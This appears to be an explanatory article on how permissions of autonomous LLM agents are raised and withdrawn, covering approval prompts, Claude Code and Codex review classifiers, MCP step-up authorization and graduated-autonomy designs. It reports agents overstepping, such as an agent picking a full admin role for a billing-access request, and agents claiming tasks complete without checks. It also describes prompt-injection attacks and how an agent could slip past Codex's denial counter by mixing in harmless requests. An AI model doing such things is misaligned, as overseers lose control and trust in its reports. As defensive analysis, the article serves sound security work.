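# Raising and withdrawing tool permissions for autonomous LLM agents

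## What a permission grant is, and why it changes while an agent works

An autonomous language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by choosing one action after another. It acts through tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email, run a command or move money. Whoever runs the agent decides which tools it may use, and usually has to revise that decision as the agent works. An agent may seem ready for larger jobs after handling a thousand routine ones, or may become unfit for its current job after reading a malicious web page. The rules for raising and withdrawing permissions while an agent is running draw on several decades of computer access control. Those written specifically for language-model agents are recent, and researchers have tried most of them only in simulation.

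Take an online shop whose customer-service agent can work at four levels:

1. read orders;
2. draft refunds, which a member of staff sends or discards;
3. issue refunds of up to $50;
4. issue refunds of up to $500.

Each of these is an authority level, one in a series of permission sets ordered from least to most permissive. A permission grant is the rule or credential that lets the agent make certain tool calls within stated limits. At level 3, the grant covers the refund tool, with a limit of $50. An upgrade moves the agent to a higher level, and a downgrade to a lower one.

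### The path of a tool call

A language model can act only by writing requests that other software carries out. When the shop's agent decides to refund $38 for a broken lamp, the model writes a structured request containing the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The surrounding software checks the request against the agent's grant and, if it passes, forwards it with a credential that the refund system accepts. The refund system makes the payment and returns a result, which the software adds to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this loop formally. A call consists of an agent, a tool and a set of arguments, its result goes back into the agent's context, and a round ends when the model requests no further call.

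Permission checks can sit at several points on this path. The software can label incoming text by source before the model reads it, to distinguish a customer's message from the shop's own instructions. It can also check the model's request before forwarding it to the refund system, which can check it again on arrival. A limit enforced by either of these last two checks holds whatever the model writes. A sentence in the model's instructions that forbids refunds above $50 doesn't give the same guarantee, because the model may follow other text instead.

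The arguments of a call matter as much as the tool. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in security research), describe a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, governed by "permission per tool". Permission per tool is too coarse for the shop, since levels 3 and 4 use the same tool and differ only in the amount.

### Identity, permission and conduct

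Who the agent is, what it may do and how well it has behaved are separate questions. The shop can verify the agent's identity with a credential and look up its permissions in the grant. To judge the agent's conduct, the shop needs trust signals, which are observations that bear on how far to rely on the agent, such as a completed task, a denied call or an alarm from a monitoring program. A trust score is a number that a system computes from past trust signals and compares with thresholds.

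Older practice often treated the first two answers as settling the third. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), another survey in the same format, notes that security designers expected a program to behave predictably once it was authenticated and authorised. But the shop's agent may be acting on a swindler's story even when the shop is certain that the refund request comes from that agent and that the amount is within the ceiling.

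### How long a grant lasts

Standing access is the traditional arrangement. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes its core as a table of users, objects and rights, in which a right exists whether or not anyone is using it and allows repeated access until someone explicitly revokes it. Under standing access, the shop's agent may issue $50 refunds tonight, next week and during a fraud investigation. Per-task access creates the right when a task needs it and removes it when the task ends, so the agent may refund one order, once, while that customer's ticket is open. Per-call access requires a separate decision for every payment.

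A grant can also expire at a time fixed in advance or be revoked before then. Revocation requires a person or monitoring program to notice a problem, while a short expiry limits the damage even if nobody does. This is one attraction of capability tokens, which are signed, usually short-lived credentials that each allow one named kind of action.

All of these rest on the principle of least privilege, that a program should hold no more authority than its task requires. This principle is awkward to apply to agents. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any agent action outside the minimal set that the user's request needs, but concede that this set is often unknown in advance. If a customer complains that a parcel never arrived, the agent may need to check the order, query the courier, refund $20 or refund $200, and it finds out which as it works. The shop can permit the $200 refund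 from the start, or grant less authority and adjust it along the way. The first option risks excess authority, meaning authority above the level that the agent's current condition supports.

### The confused deputy

Concern about programs that misuse legitimate authority on someone else's behalf dates back at least to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote statistics to a file in that directory, so its maintainers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite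 the billing records.

Hardy says the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its own directory, and it could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only one of many files. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

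Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the shop's authority to pay refunds but takes requests from customers, who do not have that authority. Hardy's remedy solves part of the problem. If the software gives the agent a capability only for the order in the open ticket, no message can make it pay a refund on a different order. The remedy does not stop a customer who lies about his own order. The agent also has a problem that Tymshare did not have, because a language model takes in its instructions and data as one stream of text,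 whereas the compiler treated the file name as a name and never as a command.

### Why fixed permissions fit agents badly

Attackers exploit that single stream through prompt injection, text in a document, message or tool result that steers an agent against its user's wishes. Ji and colleagues tried it on a smart-home assistant that could read out messages from guests and open the front door. They combined the owner's request to hear the messages with an attacker's line telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and open the door. They report that the attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist such text. Their own system, SEAgent, enforces policies outside the model and stopped every attack in the benchmarks they ran. However, they tested SEAgent themselves and assumed that an agent oversteps only when hostile input prompts it to,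 so the results don't cover plain mistakes.

An agent can also do harm by mistake while acting within a valid grant. Shi and colleagues discuss the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly caused many users' WeChat and Alipay accounts to be frozen in December 2025, after they asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale goods. In their reconstruction, no attacker was involved and every permission check passed. The agent had permission to simulate screen taps, but it tapped every 50 milliseconds and triggered the platforms' bot defences.

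Shi and colleagues use cases like these to argue that there is a "trust-authorization mismatch", in which permissions stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes with what it has just read and planned. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links, and the permission check allows both.

The paper also includes a proof that no general method can determine whether an agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. An agent could be built to simulate an arbitrary program and delete the root directory, which is forbidden, if and only if that program halts. A checker that could predict the deletion would therefore solve the halting problem, which no general method can do. The paper relies too heavily on this proof. The same reasoning applies to ordinary software, which companies have run under fixed permissions for decades.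 The proof also concerns predicting what an agent will attempt, and a refund system can reject every payment above $50 without that prediction. The $50 limit can't distinguish a deserved $38 refund from an undeserved one, but the email example shows that problem without a proof.

In place of fixed grants, Shi and colleagues propose weighing trust against risk at each call:

safety margin ratio = (trust in the agent's beliefs × trust in its intention) ÷ risk of the action

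Trust in beliefs depends on where the information came from, how certain the model is, and whether its reasoning is coherent. Trust in the intention depends on the tool and on how safe its output is likely to be. Risk is the largest of three quantities: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects reach. The call runs above a high threshold, the system blocks it below a low one, and a person decides in between.

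In one worked example, a web advertisement contains hidden text that tells a phone's assistant to transfer money. The authors assign a trust of 0.1 to the web source and 0.9 to the text recognition, which multiply to 0.09 for beliefs. They set the intention at 0.3 and the risk at 1.0. The resulting ratio is 0.027, below the threshold of 1.5.

The authors chose these numbers rather than measuring them. If trust cannot rise above 1, no transfer with a risk of 1.0 could reach a ratio of 1.5, even one that the phone's owner explicitly ordered. The example also departs from the rule, since a ratio that low calls for a refusal, but the authors' system asks the user whether to proceed. Still, the example shows a limit of trust scores based on past conduct. Such a score would not have changed, because the agent had done nothing wrong until it read the advertisement.

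### What older access control contributed

Access-control researchers began to move beyond the fixed table of rights well before language-model agents existed. Park and Sandhu's usage control adds checks that continue during access, so that a system can end a session as soon as a condition fails. Park and Sandhu wrote in 2004 that systems rarely implemented such checks. Usage control also lets each use of a right change the attributes that later decisions depend on. For example, the shop could give its agent a daily allowance of $300 that shrinks with each refund. A ceiling on single payments does not limit the total, so twenty refunds of $49, each within level 3, could add up to $980.

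*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, by McGraw (2009) of the US National Security Agency, starts from field commanders who share classified information under poor security because an operation depends on it. The proposed system estimates the security risk of each request in real time and compares it with what policy allows. Where policy permits, a strong operational need can outweigh an unacceptable risk, and the system uses the record of past decisions in later ones. The scheme was meant to loosen access as well as restrict it, on the ground that refusing information can sometimes do more damage than sharing it. Most writing on agents, by contrast, treats adaptive permission as a means of restraint.

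*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, sets out zero trust, a security model that drops the assumption that everything inside a company's network is safe. The guidance compares the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. Under zero trust, a decision point approves or denies each request for access, and an enforcement point close to the resource carries out the decision. Access lasts for a session, with the least privilege the task needs, and the system keeps re-evaluating it while the session runs. The decision may depend on a score that combines identity, the state of the device and past behaviour. When the score is too low, the system can refuse access or reduce it, for instance by allowing a file to be read but not changed. For the shop's agent, such a reduction would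 be a downgrade from level 3 to level 2.

### False alarms and missed failures

All of these schemes depend on the quality of what they observe. Rose and colleagues expect a new system to deny requests it should approve while it is being tuned. They also warn that a system that judges each request alone can miss an attacker who stays within an account's normal role. To show how history can help, they describe a personnel officer who usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. The increase could come from a thief using a stolen password or from the annual pay review.

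The shop faces both errors. Suppose a pallet of lamps arrives cracked and the agent, at level 3, correctly issues forty refunds in an afternoon. A monitor for bursts of payments raises an alarm, and the shop downgrades the agent to drafting. This is a false alarm, a bad trust signal produced by acceptable behaviour. Annoyed customers wait while a member of staff spends the evening approving drafts.

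Suppose a customer whose lamp arrived intact pastes in a message that persuades the agent to refund $45. The amount is under the ceiling, the order exists and no monitor flags the refund. This is a missed failure, harmful behaviour that produces no bad trust signal. A more sensitive monitor would catch more of these but would also raise more false alarms like the one on the afternoon of the cracked pallet. An asymmetric rule, which needs less evidence to downgrade an agent than to upgrade it, makes each false alarm more disruptive, because the agent loses its level at once and regains it slowly. The rule has no effect on the missed $45 refund until somebody notices it. The refund system has also recorded a completed payment, which counts towards level 4 if the shop promotes its agent on completed payments.

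## Asking for permission at the moment of need: approval prompts in coding agents

The shop could define four levels in advance because refunds are much alike. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, needs a less predictable range of actions. To fix a failing test, it may read twenty files, install a package, delete a cache and push the result to a shared repository. Most coding agents therefore ask for permission as they work, using an approval prompt that shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. Approving the action raises the agent's permissions for at least that one call. A busy user may answer hundreds of prompts in a day.

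Claude Code and Codex, the two best-documented coding agents, ask for permission at different points. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command. OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system, and asks when the agent tries to act outside it. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. It also asks before calling any connected tool labelled as destructive, which helps only if the tool's maker has labelled it honestly.

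### What each answer leaves behind

Suppose the agent tries to run a Python script that tests the shop's refund code. "Allow once" permits that call, and the same command tomorrow will bring up another prompt. A denial blocks the call, though the agent may try another way to do the task. "Allow always" saves a rule that gives the agent standing access. The user has judged only one command, but the rule will still apply next month when the agent is doing something else.

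Rules that allow commands by pattern permit more than approval of a single command does. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(python:*)` permits any shell command that begins with "python". Because Python is a general-purpose programming language, this rule lets the agent do almost anything, including deleting a folder or sending files to a stranger.

Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen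 and colleagues, 2026) found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that starts with "python".

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, recommends narrow patterns such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust program's tests. Even that pattern allows more than it appears to, because an agent that can edit the tests can put any code in them. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of authority that remains after an agent has used it, distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping authority minimal over an agent's lifetime.

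### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 proposed commands were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Testing whether they read the prompts requires inserting a command they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in approval prompts. Through a research vendor, it had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught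 about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at stake. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it could also occur if people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the point at which the dangerous command appeared. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a more motivated group could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss half of them.

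Users also review fewer individual actions as they gain experience. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, users go from interrupting about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

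The study, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes the shift as "a steady accumulation of trust", but also notes that some users may be changing a default they never liked. People who dislike the agent rarely reach session 750, so part of the rise may come from these users dropping out. Whatever the cause, watching an agent and interrupting it is a weaker safeguard than prior approval for irreversible actions.

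### A classifier in place of the prompt

Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which another language model answers most approval prompts on the user's behalf, on 24 March 2026 (Simon Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, posted the same day). In August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system sorts tool calls. Reads and searches run immediately, as do calls that a narrow user rule permits. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because version control lets the user inspect and reverse them. The remaining calls, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

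The classifier evaluates what a command would do as well as how it is written, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier also reviews the script. It treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion of branches on a shared server.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't bias it toward approval. It also withholds tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. As a result, when the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

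Anthropic measured false alarms and missed failures on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Missed failures | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed failures | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but it raises misses to about 2.6 times their earlier rate on the real actions and 3.2 times on the synthetic ones. The 17% is also imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

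In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as covering a later, similar one. "Allow always" has the same problem, but there the user can find and delete the rule. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

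Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, sends requests to leave the sandbox to a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer denies actions it rates as a critical risk and allows high-risk ones only with sufficient authorisation from the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. Users would have had to review all 720 themselves under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

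OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results. This gives it context that Anthropic's classifier lacks, but also exposes it to text written by the agent or an attacker. When Anthropic experimentally gave its classifier the same kinds of material, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. The two companies tested different models on different cases, so their results don't show which design is better.

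OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It approved 99.1% of real requests in a sample that OpenAI compared with users' own approvals. The other 0.9% can't all count as false alarms, because users who approve by habit will have approved some requests they should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that an agent hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless.

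Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of that gap must come from the models, because an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with permission checks off, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Auto-review therefore reduced the success rate far more than auto mode did, because GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable to begin with. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

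### What happens after repeated denials

When Claude Code or Codex denies a call, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer method without working around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. Codex interrupts the current turn after three denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

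Both rules are asymmetric, since a few denials are enough to stop the agent from proceeding without a person. Isolated false alarms would seldom trigger them. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before accumulating twenty mistaken denials. But mistaken denials cluster. If the classifier misjudges a legitimate deployment command, it will probably misjudge the next two versions as well, and those three denials would trigger one of the rules.

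An agent could also exploit how denials are counted. In Codex, any request that isn't denied resets the count of consecutive denials. By mixing in enough harmless requests, an agent could receive nine denials in every 50 reviews indefinitely without triggering the interruption. Claude Code prevents this by keeping a running total for the session, but in a long session, occasional false alarms can add up to the limit.

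The downgrade in Claude Code moves decisions from a classifier to a person, although the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and people caught 13.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a user called in after three denials has a reason to look closely, and the testers had none. Still, Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish that this downgrade makes the next action safer.

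Codex lets the user override a denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval attached, and the reviewer can still refuse if policy doesn't let the user authorize that kind of action. Unlike "allow always", this approval doesn't grant ongoing access.

### Step-up requests in the Model Context Protocol

In the systems above, software on the agent's side decides when to ask for permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets the service receiving a call demand further permission. A program that connects through MCP can present an access token, a credential that carries named permissions called scopes, such as `files:read`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the 25 November 2025 revision added support for consenting to additional scopes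 during use.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the July 2026 revision, calls the procedure step-up authorization. Suppose an agent has permission to read files and tries to write one:

1. The server refuses the call with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the missing scope, `files:write`.
2. The client, meaning the software that runs the agent, adds that scope to those it has already requested.
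3. It sends the user to an authorization server, which asks for consent.
4. If the user agrees, the client receives a new token and tries the call again.

The client should limit its retries and treat continued refusal as permanent. The server names the missing permission, which is an advantage over an ordinary prompt because the agent can't describe a request for write access as something milder.

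Permissions accumulate under this procedure. The second step combines old scopes with new ones so that the agent doesn't lose access it may need again, and no later step removes a scope when the task ends. The November revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), went further by letting a server ask for related scopes that "commonly work together" with the missing one, which meant asking the user to approve access that the task had not yet required. It also advised authorization servers to issue short-lived tokens in case someone steals one.

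WorkOS, a company that sells login and authorization software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the call goes ahead, and the protocol gives the server no standard way to require that a person confirm it now. Step-up requests, which deal with missing permission, don't help when the agent already has permission but that permission is stale.

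Support for the procedure has also been patchy. WunderGraph, a software company, tried the official example client and concluded in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that the problem is not yet solved. A bug report from February 2026, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, describes a version of the Cursor code editor that offered no way to grant the missing scope during a session. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process, which encourages people to grant everything at the start.

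### Working out the least permission a task needs

A server can specify the scope for a single call, but a task may involve many calls and several ways to authorise each. Agents do not reliably choose the narrowest way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

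Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take this choice away from the language model. Their system reads each service's public documentation to find which calls each scope permits. If every call under one scope is also available under another, the second ranks above the first. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

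minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if the system requests scope v and 0 if it does not

Every call in the plan must fall under at least one requested scope. The penalty for a scope is the number of different calls it permits.

Suppose the shop's agent must look up an order and a delivery. An "orders" scope permits three kinds of call, a "deliveries" scope permits four, and a "support" scope permits six, including both lookups. The solver requests "support" because six is less than the two narrow scopes' total of seven. Choosing the narrowest scope for each lookup separately would have selected "orders" and "deliveries" instead.

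Counting calls is a crude measure of danger, since it rates a scope with six ways to read data as more dangerous than one with two ways to read and two ways to delete. Zhu and colleagues allow other measures, but somebody has to choose them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. If several sets tie, the optimization does not favor the safer one.

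MiniScope then asks the user to allow the new scopes always, until the session ends, once, or not at all. It also checks each call before it reaches the service, and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent. In one example, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user again, this time for full access to the mailbox. The user can see that answering an email shouldn't require permission to delete, and refuses. If the user had already granted full access, no prompt would have appeared.

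In tests on invented requests to ten real services, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1–6% to running time compared with an agent without permission checks. That figure leaves out the time people spend answering prompts, which may well exceed the added running time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations of least privilege should count user burden and wrongly denied calls as well as delay and attacks prevented.

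Zhu and colleagues estimated the number of prompts by simulating three months of Gmail use. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user. One user, played by a language model told to be careful about security, got a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each kind of call separately. Another always chose "Always allow" and soon got no more prompts, because the agent already had every permission it used. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether anyone would read the prompts.

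The solver also found excess permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 kinds of call when its advertised functions needed 32, and the excess included permission to modify and delete emails.

### Does a human approver slow upgrades?

Requiring a person's consent slows upgrades meaningfully only if the person stops to think. Clicking "yes" takes a second, and a user who clicks out of habit adds that delay without scrutinizing the request. After the user chooses "allow always", there is no delay either. A long record of approvals would also be a poor basis for raising an agent's permissions, because it partly reflects users' clicking habits.

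The agent also shapes the request, since it chooses the command, the timing and usually the explanation that the user reads beforehand. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A tired user might have missed it, because the request concerned billing access, as the user expected.

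Defenders of human approval can argue that people would pay attention if they saw fewer, well-chosen prompts. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. However, people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another design, so the difference doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in a plan. The experiment is more discouraging, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

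Those commands were hidden among routine ones, though. The three requests that reached a person in OpenAI's snapshot had each failed an automated review first, which gives the user a specific reason to be suspicious. I expect people to do better on such prompts, but neither company reports how often they do. Automated review needs human backup because, as Willison points out, an 89% success rate still lets 11% of dangerous commands run.

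Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more effort than answering yes to a prompt.

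## Promotion on a track record, demotion on one failure

A user who answers approval prompts judges an agent one call at a time. The shop could instead check its agent's draft refunds for a few months and, if they were sound, let the agent pay refunds without asking. Several designs from 2026 turn this idea into written rules, most of which upgrade an agent slowly and downgrade it fast. These speeds were chosen largely by judgement, but simple probability shows when such an asymmetric rule makes sense and how long a good record has to be.

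### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most explicit formula for upgrades. In their design an agent holds authority separately for each skill, so the shop's agent could pay refunds alone while a person still approves its replies to complaints. Each skill sits at one of four authority levels:

1. the agent watches people do the work and produces nothing;
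2. it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them;
3. it prepares outputs for real use, and a person approves each one before it takes effect;
4. it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

The first upgrade needs only a person's authorization after a period of observation. Later upgrades depend on the correction rate, calculated over a window of consecutive outputs:

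correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in the window

The system upgrades the skill only if all of these conditions hold:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling;
- where the organisation has a validated quality scorer, a set share of the outputs reaches its passing score;
- a person has recorded approval of the upgrade.

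Suppose the shop has no scorer and uses windows of 50 draft refunds, with a 4% ceiling on the correction rate. If staff correct five drafts in the first window and one in the fourth, that rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, and a manager may approve the upgrade.

An agent whose drafts never need correcting can't meet the first condition, because its correction rate can't fall below zero, but an agent that starts badly and improves can. An operator in a hurry to promote an agent could also produce the required improvement by giving it the hardest cases first. Waiving the condition for agents whose correction rate is already very low would solve the first problem.

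The system automatically lowers a skill's level when the correction rate exceeds a second threshold, or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. Weber and Taneja chose not to downgrade a skill after a single failure, because ordinary variation in the outputs would then move the agent back and forth between levels. After a downgrade, the agent must meet all the conditions again and a person must approve it again.

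The correction rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend planting known errors from time to time. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer caught the same share of faulty refunds, an agent with a 10% error rate would have a correction rate of about 1.4%, well below the shop's ceiling. At the top level nobody reviews every output, so the correction rate can fall because people have stopped looking. Any downgrade from that level must rely heavily on automatic checks.

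For those checks, the system scores outputs on six qualities, such as whether they stick to approved sources and offer a clear next step. A score can fall because the agent has got worse, the expert it imitates has changed methods, or the organisation has changed its standards. Weber and Taneja reserve rollback and closer review for the first case. Treating the other two as failures would produce false alarms.

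Weber and Taneja's pilot tested the scoring with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model wrote the answers and another graded them from 0 to 1. The average grade fell from 0.957 on the original topics to 0.930 on a new topic, where the grade for a clear next step was only 0.770. Switching to another method of composing answers brought the average back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, and the pilot never upgraded or downgraded a skill, so the formula remains untested.

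### Cycles, proofs and scores

In *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, an agent must complete at least three working cycles at the first level before it can move up, five at the second and eight at the third. During that time, its error rate must stay below a threshold and it must make no critical errors. The team must also have enough people to carry out the checks that the next level requires. In Bara's worked example, cycles last two weeks, so an agent needs at least 32 weeks to move from the lowest level to the highest.

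One critical error triggers an immediate downgrade. An error rate above the threshold for two cycles in a row also triggers one, as does a shortage of reviewers, and any team member can downgrade the agent without approval. Bara wants downgrades to be routine because organisations under pressure tend to keep delegating more. He describes his thresholds as "reasoned estimates" and has not tried the framework in the field. In his invented example, the team's sampling misses a faulty software test, and the team responds by raising the share of such tests it checks from 15% to 25%, without downgrading the agent.

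Both designs assume that somebody can tell good work from bad. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examines how often a coding agent's work comes with evidence, using 45 sessions in which one developer worked with the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. An estimated 23.4% of the episodes that changed code (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without any check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim. If the developer's employer gave the agent more permissions for completing such items, it would be relying on the agent's claim alone for more than half of them. The developer may have tested some of the work by hand, which the logs would not show.

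Khan and Kumar K S propose five authority levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended, with an evidence requirement for every level above the lowest. For example, an agent may return edits without step-by-step approval only if every claim that work is complete is backed by a check or carries a warning. The system automatically downgrades the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, which could happen after a model update. They did not test these levels, and their prototype records that a check ran but not whether the code passed, so a failed test would currently count towards an upgrade.

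The Amazon Web Services blog post *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a trust score from 0 to 100, computed over an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts at the lowest of four levels, where it can only read and list. At the top level, which begins at 91 points, it has full access and people audit its actions afterwards.

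To move up, an agent's score must stay at least five points above the next level's floor for the whole 50-action window, but the agent moves down only when its score falls to its current level's floor or below. It enters the top level at 96 and loses it around 91. This gap, known as hysteresis, prevents an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between levels. The published rules for upgrades don't mention human approval. AWS sells the components of the design and reports no test of it.

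One failure barely changes a score averaged over 50 actions. If accuracy is the share of correct actions, each mistake lowers the overall score by half a point, so ten mistakes would take an agent only from 96 to 91. The average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80 and could still execute and modify things. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and downgrades the agent at once if its safety score falls below it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) extends this to every essential condition, so that one failed or unanswered check blocks the action, however good the other results are.

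AWS also downgrades an agent when it detects prompt injection, which it does partly by matching tool calls against known attack phrases. If the shop's agent copies a customer's suspicious message into a report to its manager, the copied text could trigger the detector even though the agent acted correctly. Any customer who knew this could get the agent downgraded by sending such a phrase. How far an alarm should reduce the agent's authority depends on how often the detector flags acceptable behaviour.

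### How many clean readings an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor inspects each refund and reports either an alarm or a clean reading. The agent is either sound or unsound, perhaps because a recent change to its instructions has made it gullible. A sound agent triggers an alarm on 1% of readings and an unsound one on 20%. Bayes' rule shows how each reading changes the odds that the agent is unsound:

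new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading from an unsound agent ÷ chance of it from a sound agent)

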